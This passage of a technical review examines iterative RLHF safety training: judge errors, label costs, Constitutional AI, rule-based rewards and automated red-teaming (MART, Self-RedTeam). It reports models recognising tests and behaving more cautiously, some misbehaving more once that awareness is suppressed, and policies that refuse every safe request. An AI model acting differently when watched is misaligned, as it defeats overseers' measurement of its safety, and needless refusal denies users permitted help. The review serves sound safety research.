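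Later versions also used more comparisons and newer reward models, and Meta added PPO after the fourth. The red-team results are good evidence that the whole development process made the model harder to attack, but they can't separate the effect of repetition from these other changes.

### An equal-sized comparison for helpfulness

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to testing the effect of repeating the rounds. They updated their reward models and policies roughly weekly for about five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on earlier data, but the new models had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much text at once.

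To remove these differences, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings and about the same number of comparisons:

| | Responses from the initial models | Best-of-K responses | Responses from the weekly RLHF models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | about 44,000 comparisons | none | none |
| Mixed data | about 15,000 | about 15,000 | about 15,000 |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on mixed data. The gain could not have come from a larger dataset or better settings, so comparisons of better models' responses seem more useful than the same number of comparisons of the initial model's responses. The researchers trained each policy only once, so the experiment isolates the effect of the data fairly well but does not test the effect of updating one policy several times.

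The comparison tests the weekly rounds less cleanly, because only a third of the mixed data came from them. Another third came from best-of-K sampling, usually with 16 responses, which requires one reward model but no reinforcement learning. Training another policy on only the initial and best-of-K data would have shown how much the weekly rounds added. Better annotators may also explain part of the gain, since the workforce changed during the project.

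The experiment also doesn't show that repeated rounds reduce harm. The weekly phase produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team data, and both policies in the experiment were trained only for helpfulness. Elsewhere in the project, models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much harder to red-team than those trained only for helpfulness, but that result shows the effect of different training data, not of additional rounds.

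The benefit of fresh comparisons might well extend to harmlessness, because the argument about distribution shift applies to any reward model. But a policy can score very well on red-teaming prompts just by refusing. Fresh comparisons might therefore add less than they do for helpfulness, unless annotators reward better ways of declining or attackers keep finding new weaknesses.

### Mistakes by model judges

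Human evaluation of every round is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Its errors matter more as the policy becomes safer. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safety method for models that process audio, checked its judge against people on 500 responses:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people 91% of the time and missed only three unsafe responses. But it flagged 14% of the safe ones as unsafe, often because of their topic rather than their content. As a result, it reported an unsafe rate of 45%, while people found 37%.

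Suppose later training reduced the true rate to 2% and the judge kept making mistakes at the same rates. The judge would report a rate of about 15.4%, and roughly seven out of eight flagged responses would be safe. If another round halved the true rate to 1%, the reported rate would fall only to 14.5%, and a developer could easily conclude that the round had achieved nothing.

Harm is even harder to measure in adversarial tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 of the responses that one model judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and safe responses. These judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

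Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. Correcting for false alarms also changed which attacks seemed to work. In one case, the attack the judge had ranked most successful became the least successful. That attack tries up to 10,000 altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

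The audit can't show how much harm judges miss, because the researchers had people label only responses that the first judge had flagged. This selection also favours cases that are hard for judges to classify, so the near-chance accuracy shouldn't be generalised to ordinary responses. In tests of new attacks, though, those difficult cases often decide the result.

Repeated training can also change a policy's style in ways that mislead a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which starting a response with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. During the development of Llama 2, Meta's red-teamers found that early models often gave unsafe content without comment, while slightly later ones called the content inappropriate and then provided it anyway. A judge influenced by the disclaimer could mistake this for progress. According to Meta, its latest models no longer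 behaved this way.

### Tests that the model recognises

Even a perfect judge can only assess what the policy does in the test. If a model recognises tests and behaves more cautiously in them, the test will understate its harmful-response rate. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. For a pair with one record of each kind, a model's scores ranked the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

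This measures what models can do when asked. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in written reasoning, and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

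Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from the open reasoning model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts and compared how often it refused depending on whether its reasoning mentioned a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning suggested a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning suggested a test of its safety.

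Some of this difference may come from the prompts, since an obviously dangerous request could make the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. When each prompt is given equal weight, the gap between responses that mention a safety test and those that don't falls from 45 percentage points to 35. The researchers describe the link as a correlation. They also chose the 55 prompts that produced the most mentions of testing, so the effect on an ordinary test would probably be smaller.

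Experiments that change the model's internal state provide more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes tests in which researchers suppressed internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. The effect seems to depend on the model and on how researchers measure it.

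Checking a model's reasoning for statements that it is being tested is not enough, because a model can recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use a particular coding style more often in tests. When they removed all detected mentions of testing from the main model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between test and normal behaviour remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. These models were deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, so the figures do not show how common the problem is.

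Repeated training may make this worse. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mentioning tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. Bharadwaj summarises other work finding that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates measured safety. A later round could therefore look safer partly because the policy has become better at spotting tests. This probably doesn't explain the results of Safe RLHF, because Alpaca-7B was small and, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), test recognition appears to grow with model size. But developers can't dismiss it for current models. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

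### An acceptance test

A developer who wants to know whether repeated training reduced harm needs to compare the final policy with the starting model and with policies trained in a single round. Suppose the repeated version used three rounds with 10,000 comparisons in each. Two single-round policies would answer different questions:

| Policy | Training data | What a comparison with the repeated version tests |
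|---|---|---|
| One round, pooled data | the same 30,000 comparisons | whether updating the policy repeatedly helped |
| One round, initial data | 30,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses | whether the whole repeated process was worth more than extra data from the start |

The pooled version needs only more computing. For the version with initial data, the developer can reuse the first round's 10,000 judgements but needs 20,000 new ones, so it may be practical only at a smaller scale. Red-teamers should spend as much time attacking the starting policy for this version as they spent on all the policies in the repeated version. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same problem as Safe RLHF, where new rounds also introduced new attacks. All the policies should have the same cost limit and the same total amount of training. Since results can vary between runs, the developer should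 train each version several times if possible.

The test attacks should come from people who have not seen the training prompts, and should include kinds of attack that are absent from training. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts is not enough, because similar prompts remain in the training set. The attackers should spend equal time on each finished policy, and the developer should then try every attack on every policy. An attack written against one policy is more likely to work on that policy, so using only attacks written against the multi-round policy would bias the comparison against it.

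People who did not label the training data should judge the responses without knowing which policy wrote them. A model judge can reduce their work if they also check a sample of the responses it doesn't flag. For example, if the judge flags 200 of 2,000 responses, people might find that 30 of the 200 are harmful, then read a random 300 of the 1,800 unflagged responses and find no harm. By the earlier arithmetic, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses, or 18, could still be harmful, so the policy's harmful-response rate on this test is between 1.5% and about 2.4%. Reading only the flagged responses would have given 1.5%, with no estimate of how many harmful responses the judge could have missed.

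The developer should also test the same policies on ordinary requests and on safe requests that sound dangerous, such as the fireworks technician's questions about safety standards. The developer should decide in advance how large an increase in refusals is acceptable, and judges should rate how helpful the answers are.

To check for test recognition, the developer can include prompts adapted from real conversations and measure how easily the policy identifies each prompt as a test. Li and colleagues recommend reporting these measurements alongside safety results. If harmful responses are more common on prompts that look like real use, the overall rate probably understates the harm in deployment. A small difference in rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the two sets of prompts may also differ in difficulty.

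The final evaluation should compare the two policies prompt by prompt. Suppose that on 1,000 independent attacks, only the single-round policy fails on 25 and only the repeated policy fails on 8. The repeated policy's harmful-response rate is then 1.7 percentage points lower. If the two policies were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the split were 18 to 15, this comparison would give no good reason to prefer the repeated policy, however far its harmful-response rate had fallen since the first round.

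## How much human feedback each round needs

The published projects show no standard number of judgements per round. Their totals range from tens of thousands of comparisons to more than a million, and Meta's reward models were still improving at the upper end. More labels of any kind make a reward model more accurate on familiar responses. Labels on the current policy's responses correct the reward model's errors on the responses that training is now making common, but a developer with a large dataset can have almost no labels of this kind.

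### What the projects collected

Prompts, responses and comparisons are counted separately, and many comparisons can come from a small range of requests. Anthropic's workers made about four comparisons per conversation, so 42,000 red-team comparisons represent roughly 10,500 conversations.

| Project | Stage | Prompts and responses | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | initial model | two responses per comparison | 44,000 helpfulness, 42,000 red-team |
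| Anthropic, 2022 | best-of-K sampling | two responses per comparison | 52,000 helpfulness, 2,000 red-team |
| Anthropic, 2022 | weekly RLHF models | two responses per comparison | 22,000 helpfulness, no red-team |
| Llama 2 | 14 weekly batches | two responses per comparison | 1,418,091, helpfulness and safety together |
| Safe RLHF | three rounds | 3 to 6 responses per prompt | 3 to 15 per prompt |
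| PKU-SafeRLHF | one collection | 44,600 prompts, 265,000 responses | 166,800 |

After the first stage, Bai and colleagues added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming. About 95% of their many harm labels were for responses from the initial model.

Meta's weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. According to *Llama 2*, this was because Meta added annotators and they became faster with practice. The last three batches supplied 45% of the total, which means that much of the data came from later models. The average response also grew from 159 to 259 tokens, so annotators had more to read for each judgement.

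PKU-SafeRLHF is a poor guide to the size of a round because Ji and colleagues did not collect it over successive rounds. Models wrote more than three quarters of its prompts, and people and AI shared the labelling. For each prompt, the dataset has about six responses but compares fewer than four of the roughly 15 possible pairs.

### Why later rounds still need labels

Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 1.5 points, then starting from 50,000 comparisons, the first 1.5 points take 50,000 new labels, the next 1.5 take 100,000, and the next take 200,000. The trend has to flatten eventually, because no model can predict choices that annotators make inconsistently. Meta had not reached that point with its 1.4 million comparisons.

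However, a more accurate reward model may not produce a much better policy. *Llama 2* argues that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the policy. But *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hou and colleagues that standard methods gained little from substantially more preference data. Distribution shift may be one reason, if the extra comparisons cover only old responses.

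Better responses are also harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of people's choices on test data from the initial model, 70% on best-of-K data and 67% on data from the weekly RLHF models. The last dataset contains no red-team comparisons, so these figures are mainly evidence about helpfulness.

Such a drop can increase the number of comparisons a developer needs to be confident that a preference is real. If people prefer one style of answer to another 67% of the time instead of 74%, the developer needs about twice as many comparisons, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50%.

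Meta saw the same trend in its annotators' ratings. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to better models, though it also asked annotators to write harder prompts over time. A team that discards weak preferences, as Anthropic did, would keep a shrinking fraction of the comparisons it pays for.

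This pattern does not always hold. Dai and colleagues report that the helpfulness reward model in Safe RLHF ranked 78%, 76% and 77% of test pairs correctly in the three rounds. They trained a new reward model and changed the mix of prompts each round, which may have kept the comparisons from getting harder.

#### The arithmetic of rare failures

For harm, the greater difficulty is that failures become rare. If a policy gives a harmful response with probability $p$, a developer needs $1/p$ prompts on average to see one. The figures below use the harmful-response rates that Dai and colleagues measured before and after their three rounds.

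| | Starting model | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | 53.08% | 2.45% |
| Prompts needed for one harmful response | about 2 | about 41 |
| Prompts needed for 1,000 harmful responses | about 1,900 | about 40,800 |
| Chance that exactly one of two responses is harmful | 50% | 4.8% |

The calculation assumes that the prompts come from the same distribution as the project's evaluation set. The last row also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to lead to a harmful response and that the two responses are independent. In practice, failures cluster on certain prompts, so mixed pairs may be even rarer.

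That row matters because pairs with one safe and one harmful response teach the reward model to tell the two apart. These make up half of all pairs at first but only about one in 21 after three rounds, when most of the rest compare two safe responses.

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed to find a harmful response, but not the amount of reading. With six responses per prompt at the later rate, about 14% of prompts would produce at least one harmful response. Because someone has to read all six, each harmful response found would still require reading about 41 responses.

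### More labels or newer labels

Anthropic's experiment with equal-sized datasets suggests that the source of the responses matters as well as the number of labels. There is a theoretical explanation for why this can happen, but it holds under fairly strict conditions.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that samples a new batch of responses from the latest policy before each update. Its central quantity is *coverage*, or how well the sampled responses reveal the differences that matter for the best policy. A large coverage coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if the initial model almost never declines a request in a useful way, comparisons of its responses contain little information about which useful refusals people prefer.

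A first batch of sufficient size moves the policy closer to the best one. The new policy produces more of the relevant responses, so the next batch is more informative and the following update more accurate. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to $\varepsilon$, the numbers of comparisons needed grow as

$$n_{\text{fresh}} \sim C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad n_{\text{fixed}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

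The second expression is a worst-case lower bound for any method that learns only from the initial policy's responses. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expressions give about 2,300 and 100,000. They leave out constants, so they show how the two requirements grow but can't be used to plan how much feedback to collect. The logarithmic rate also can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because human choices are noisy even when the responses are well chosen. Fresh sampling avoids the extra data that poor coverage would otherwise require.

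The proof assumes that:

- people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no systematic errors;
- the policy belongs to a simple family, in which a linear function of known features adjusts the initial model's probabilities, and the best policy is in that family;
- the best policy's responses vary along every relevant feature, and coverage improves in a regular way as the policy approaches it;
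- each batch is large enough, and prompts always come from the same distribution.

The last condition limits how far the theory applies to harm. Attackers keep changing their prompts, and a policy that has converged on one set of requests may still fail on another.

A fixed dataset can be enough if its coverage is good. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for fixed-dataset learning that depend on how well the data cover the relevant policies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier theorem that DPO on fixed data needs coverage of all possible responses, while methods that generate their own responses need only partial coverage. Kim and colleagues design a sampling scheme that removes the dependence on the initial model's coverage and converges in two rounds. Careful selection can therefore replace many rounds of fresh sampling, at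 least when the relevant features are known.

#### Smaller rounds, more often

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested several schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline method used only comparisons of the initial model's responses. The periodic method collected comparisons in rounds of 25,600. Each round, it reset the reward model and the policy to their initial weights and retrained them on all the data so far. The online method updated both models after every 64 comparisons, without resetting them.

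All the alternatives did much better than the offline method with the same number of labels. The researchers report that periodic training improves as the rounds get shorter, although each extra round requires another full retraining. For a fixed budget, this favours several modest rounds over one or two large ones. But Kim and colleagues' guarantee fails if a batch is too small to move the policy reliably towards the best one.

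Updating after every 64 comparisons also has practical problems. Annotators have to respond continuously, which leaves little time to inspect a batch before training on it. Earlier online methods also collapsed after enough updates, which Asghari's team prevented by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response.

### Choosing what to label

A developer can get by with fewer labels by asking people only about comparisons that are hard to predict. The fourth method that Asghari and colleagues tested does this with an *ensemble*, a set of 100 small networks that share most of the reward model but start from different random weights. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Each network predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response in a pair to the other, and the algorithm picks the pair whose predictions vary most.

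Imagine an ensemble of three networks and three candidate pairs:

| Pair | Predicted probabilities | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | the networks expect a clear preference |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | the networks expect a tie |
| C | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.107 | the networks disagree |

The algorithm would select C for labeling. It would skip B, even though either label is equally likely, because another label would probably give the reward model no new information. This helps avoid labeling the near-ties that fill later rounds. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

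With this selection, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the performance of the offline method with 200,000. This tenfold saving comes from both fresh responses and better selection. The offline method trains in a single round, so a developer who already trains in rounds would save less.

The researchers project a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed when their method uses a million, but this extends the offline method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human judges and was also used to calculate the final win rates. The prompts covered general tasks such as writing, coding and maths. The experiment is strong evidence that selection can work, but it does not measure how far selection would reduce the number of human judgements of harm needed.

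Other recent work also supports choosing which examples to label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that adaptive selection was significantly more efficient than random sampling when labels were scarce. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that two active selection methods consistently beat earlier rules of thumb on reward-model benchmarks and in the models trained on the data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem.

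A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cautions that many selection methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how well these approximations work for deep networks. Selection can also miss harmful responses. If every network in the ensemble has learned that an apology makes a response safe, they will all give a high score to an apology followed by bomb instructions, and the algorithm won't send it to annotators. A developer should therefore send annotators some randomly chosen pairs as well. A random sample is also necessary for estimating the harmful-response rate, because the selected pairs are deliberately unrepresentative.

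The review also discusses choosing annotators. One common model gives each annotator $j$ a reliability parameter $\beta_j$, which multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores. For a difference of 1.5, an annotator with $\beta_j = 1$ picks the higher-scoring response 82% of the time, and one with $\beta_j = 0.2$ picks it 57% of the time. Asking the first annotator yields more information per label if both judge by the same standard. But if the second has a different view of harm, the model treats the disagreement as noise, and selecting for reliability would remove that view from the data.

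#### Red-teaming as selection

Asghari and colleagues selected among responses and left the selection of prompts to future work. Prompt selection probably matters more for harm, and red-teamers already do it by hand.

If 30% of new attacks succeed against a policy that fails on 2.45% of the old prompts, finding one harmful response takes about three new attacks instead of 41 old prompts. Red-teaming then saves effort as long as each attack takes less than about 12 times as long as testing an old prompt. This advantage can shrink because successful attacks also become harder to find, as Meta's red-teamers found with Llama 2.

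### Getting more from existing labels

Wolf and colleagues found in simulations that it was better to pool the comparisons from every round. Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets to start training before its own annotations arrived, and kept them in its pool afterwards, though many concerned other models and tasks. It saw no sign that they hurt the reward models later, and thought they might make those models harder to exploit.

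Labels collected for one quality can also help train a reward model for another. Meta trained its safety reward model on a mixture containing 10% helpfulness data, which especially improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. Such pairs become more common as the policy improves.

Asking annotators for slightly more information about each response can help more than asking for another comparison. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss based on annotators' safe and unsafe labels. The model's accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses it caught at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Using the strength of each preference helped less. The best setting raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%.

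Neither these methods nor the reweighting that Ackermann and colleagues tested can show how the latest policy fails. Reusing old labels therefore reduces the total number of labels needed much more than it reduces the need for labels on the latest policy's outputs.

### What the labels cost

Few projects publish what they paid annotators. Dai and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF's annotators earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times the local average. If all 70 worked an eight-hour day, their wages would have totaled between $3,900 and $5,100 for the day. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators at $8.02 to $9.07 an hour, when Beijing's hourly minimum wage was $3.69. These wage figures exclude the annotation company's fee, quality checks and the researchers' time.

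Neither paper gives a cost per comparison, but if each one took two minutes, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have taken about 47,000 hours. At Safe RLHF's pay rate, that would have cost between $330,000 and $430,000, though Meta may well have paid more.

The cost of finding a harmful response rises much faster than the cost of a label. If an annotator earns $8 an hour and checks one response a minute, finding 1,000 harmful responses would cost about $250 before training, when the failure rate is 53.08%, and about $5,400 after three rounds, when it is 2.45%.

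Labels can also become more expensive as the models improve. Anthropic raised its workers' pay when they switched to best-of-K models, because generating up to 16 candidates slowed each reply. Later rounds may also need more specialists, who cost more than general annotators. A crowdworker can recognise an insult, but judging whether the latest policy's instructions for an explosive would work may require a chemist.

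## Replacing human judgements with model judgements

Human judgements of harm become more expensive with each round, because failures become rarer and harder to assess. Since 2022, developers have handed parts of the annotators' work to language models, which compare responses, check them against written rules and write new attacks. People still decide the rules, and the judging models often depend on human labels.

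### Comparisons based on written principles

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They started from an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, so it often complied with dangerous requests. They then wrote 16 short principles for rewriting responses and another 16 for comparing them. One tells the judging model to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The method has five steps:

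1. The helpful assistant answers a red-team prompt.
2. The researchers' instructions tell it to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. This step runs four times for each prompt.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the original pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.
4. The fine-tuned model gives two answers to each red-team prompt. A judging model picks one, as in a multiple-choice test, using a randomly chosen principle.
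5. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The judging model made one comparison for each prompt, and the researchers mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The experiment covered a single round, but the same judging model could label a later policy's answers with no new human work.

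The labels record how confident the judging model was. If it gives option A a probability of 0.3 and option B a probability of 0.1, the label is 75% for A. This worked much better than recording only the winner. In a variant, the judge reasoned in writing first and became almost certain of every choice, so the researchers limited its labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, and a label of 60% to a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

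Bai and colleagues compared the model's judgements with human ones in two ways. They first wrote 438 pairs of answers and marked the better answer in each. Large models that reasoned before choosing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. In the second test, crowdworkers held new conversations with the trained policies. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the policies trained on AI labels less harmful than those trained on human labels.

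The second test was an uneven comparison, however, because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, whose workers had often rewarded evasive answers. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and they suspect that this lowered the scores of the policy trained on human labels. The result shows that developers can revise a page of principles more easily than a large dataset, but not that the model judged harm better than people would have under the same instructions.

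It is hard to trace how the principles affect the assistant's answers. The assistant's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, though the researchers report that it made the rewritten answers more varied.

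### Rewards from explicit rules

An instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wanted more control. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), they wrote simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. Their rules specify which statements should be true for each kind of request. The model being trained should briefly refuse requests for criminal advice, refuse sympathetically when a message is about self-harm, and fully answer safe requests.

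A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward adds these probabilities, each with a weight, to the score of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for statement $i$ and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. In the following invented example, the user asks for criminal advice, and the weights are +1 for refusing, −2 for judgemental language and −4 for forbidden content.

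| Response | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Forbidden content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.29 |
| The requested advice | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −2.38 |

The helpfulness score alone would favour the criminal advice. With the rules added, the brief refusal comes first and the advice last.

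To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then adjusted the weights until a better response scored at least one point higher than a worse one wherever possible. This adjustment takes a few minutes on a laptop. Humans supplied the safety policy, the rules and the 518 labelled responses that the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. Training also depended on ordinary human comparisons of helpfulness.

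For comparison, annotators who had worked with the same safety policy for months rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first policy trained on their ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts had come with a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model had not learned to mark such refusals down. The researchers added the missing examples and trained the policy again. Members of the team then judged the final policies without knowing which was which:

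| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because they gave the better balance. But the policy trained on human ratings was safer, and the difference was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where it gave unsafe responses 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the rule-trained policy. The rates were 1.2% and 4.8% when measured with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier. A developer who cares much more about rare harmful answers than about refusals might well choose the human ratings.

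The balance also depends on the weights. In experiments with smaller policies, a large hand-set weight on the rules made the policy about as safe as the human ratings did, with far fewer refusals. The main advantage of the rules may therefore be that developers can adjust them quickly. Rules can also compensate for old data, since adding them to a reward model fitted to outdated safety labels made the policy safer and led it to refuse fewer safe requests.

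The grader has to be a capable model. The largest one judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, but the next largest managed only 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than guessing on balanced yes-or-no questions. Even the 93.6% may be an overestimate, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on many of the same examples. Mislabelling a prompt can do more damage than misjudging one statement, because it applies the wrong set of rules. Human labellers disagreed with 15% of the automatic labels that marked a prompt as safe to answer. The configurable reward models of 2026 take written rules as input, but they too need someone to write the rules.

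### Training an attacker alongside the policy

Automatic judges make new comparisons cheap, but each round also needs prompts that still draw out harm. *MART*, a project at Meta, automates both. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with about 2,400 adversarial prompts written by people and fine-tuned one language model to write similar prompts. A second model, the target, had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. Each round then went as follows:

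1. The attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the previous round.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models score every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. The prompts that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker.
5. The answers that score well on both scales become training examples for the target.

Both models learn by supervised fine-tuning, so MART uses no reinforcement learning. In the first round, few answers were good enough, so the researchers added a safety instruction to the prompts to get more. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt. The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model rated unsafe.

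| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

By the second round, the target failed on only a tenth of the fixed test but almost a third of the new attacks. The attacker had adapted to the target, as a human red team would. By the fourth round, the attacker succeeded too rarely to provide enough material for a fifth. The researchers suggest bringing in human red-teamers or other attack methods at that point.

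Training the attacker clearly helped. An attacker that was only shown examples of successful attacks, not trained on them, succeeded least and improved the target least. Another method, which adds optimised strings of odd text to a request, did best in the first round but lost most of its effect once the target had received some safety training.

Human judges found a smaller improvement on the fixed test than the reward model did. They rated 17.2% of answers unsafe before training and 8.0% afterwards, a fall of about half, compared with 85% according to the reward model. Since the same reward model had selected the target's training data, the target may have learned to produce answers that it scores well. But the reward model also found only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Ge and colleagues did not train. It seems to underestimate harm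 in carefully worded answers, whichever model wrote them, and to overestimate it in careless ones. This would exaggerate the improvement when a model's answers become more careful.

MART also relied on human work beyond its 2,400 prompts. Its two reward models came from the Llama 2 project, which had collected more than a million human comparisons. The reward models stayed fixed throughout the four rounds, so the attacker could find prompts that led to failures they detected, but no new human judgements could correct the reward models' own errors.

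### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single model as both attacker and defender, with no pause between attack and defence. As the attacker, the model rewrites requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It should disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, the same model answers the rewritten requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

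WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for harmfulness and another for refusing or answering appropriately. If both amounts are 1, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
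| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. But this reward also discourages answers like GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request. If WildGuard labelled that request harmful and the reply safe but not a refusal, a flat refusal would earn two more points.

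The model also earns rewards for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer and, when it plays the attacker, for preserving the intent of the original request. The training algorithm, a simpler relative of PPO, standardises each role's rewards separately so that one model can learn from opposite goals. The researchers also had the model imitate 30,000 of its own earlier responses during training to protect its ordinary conversation.

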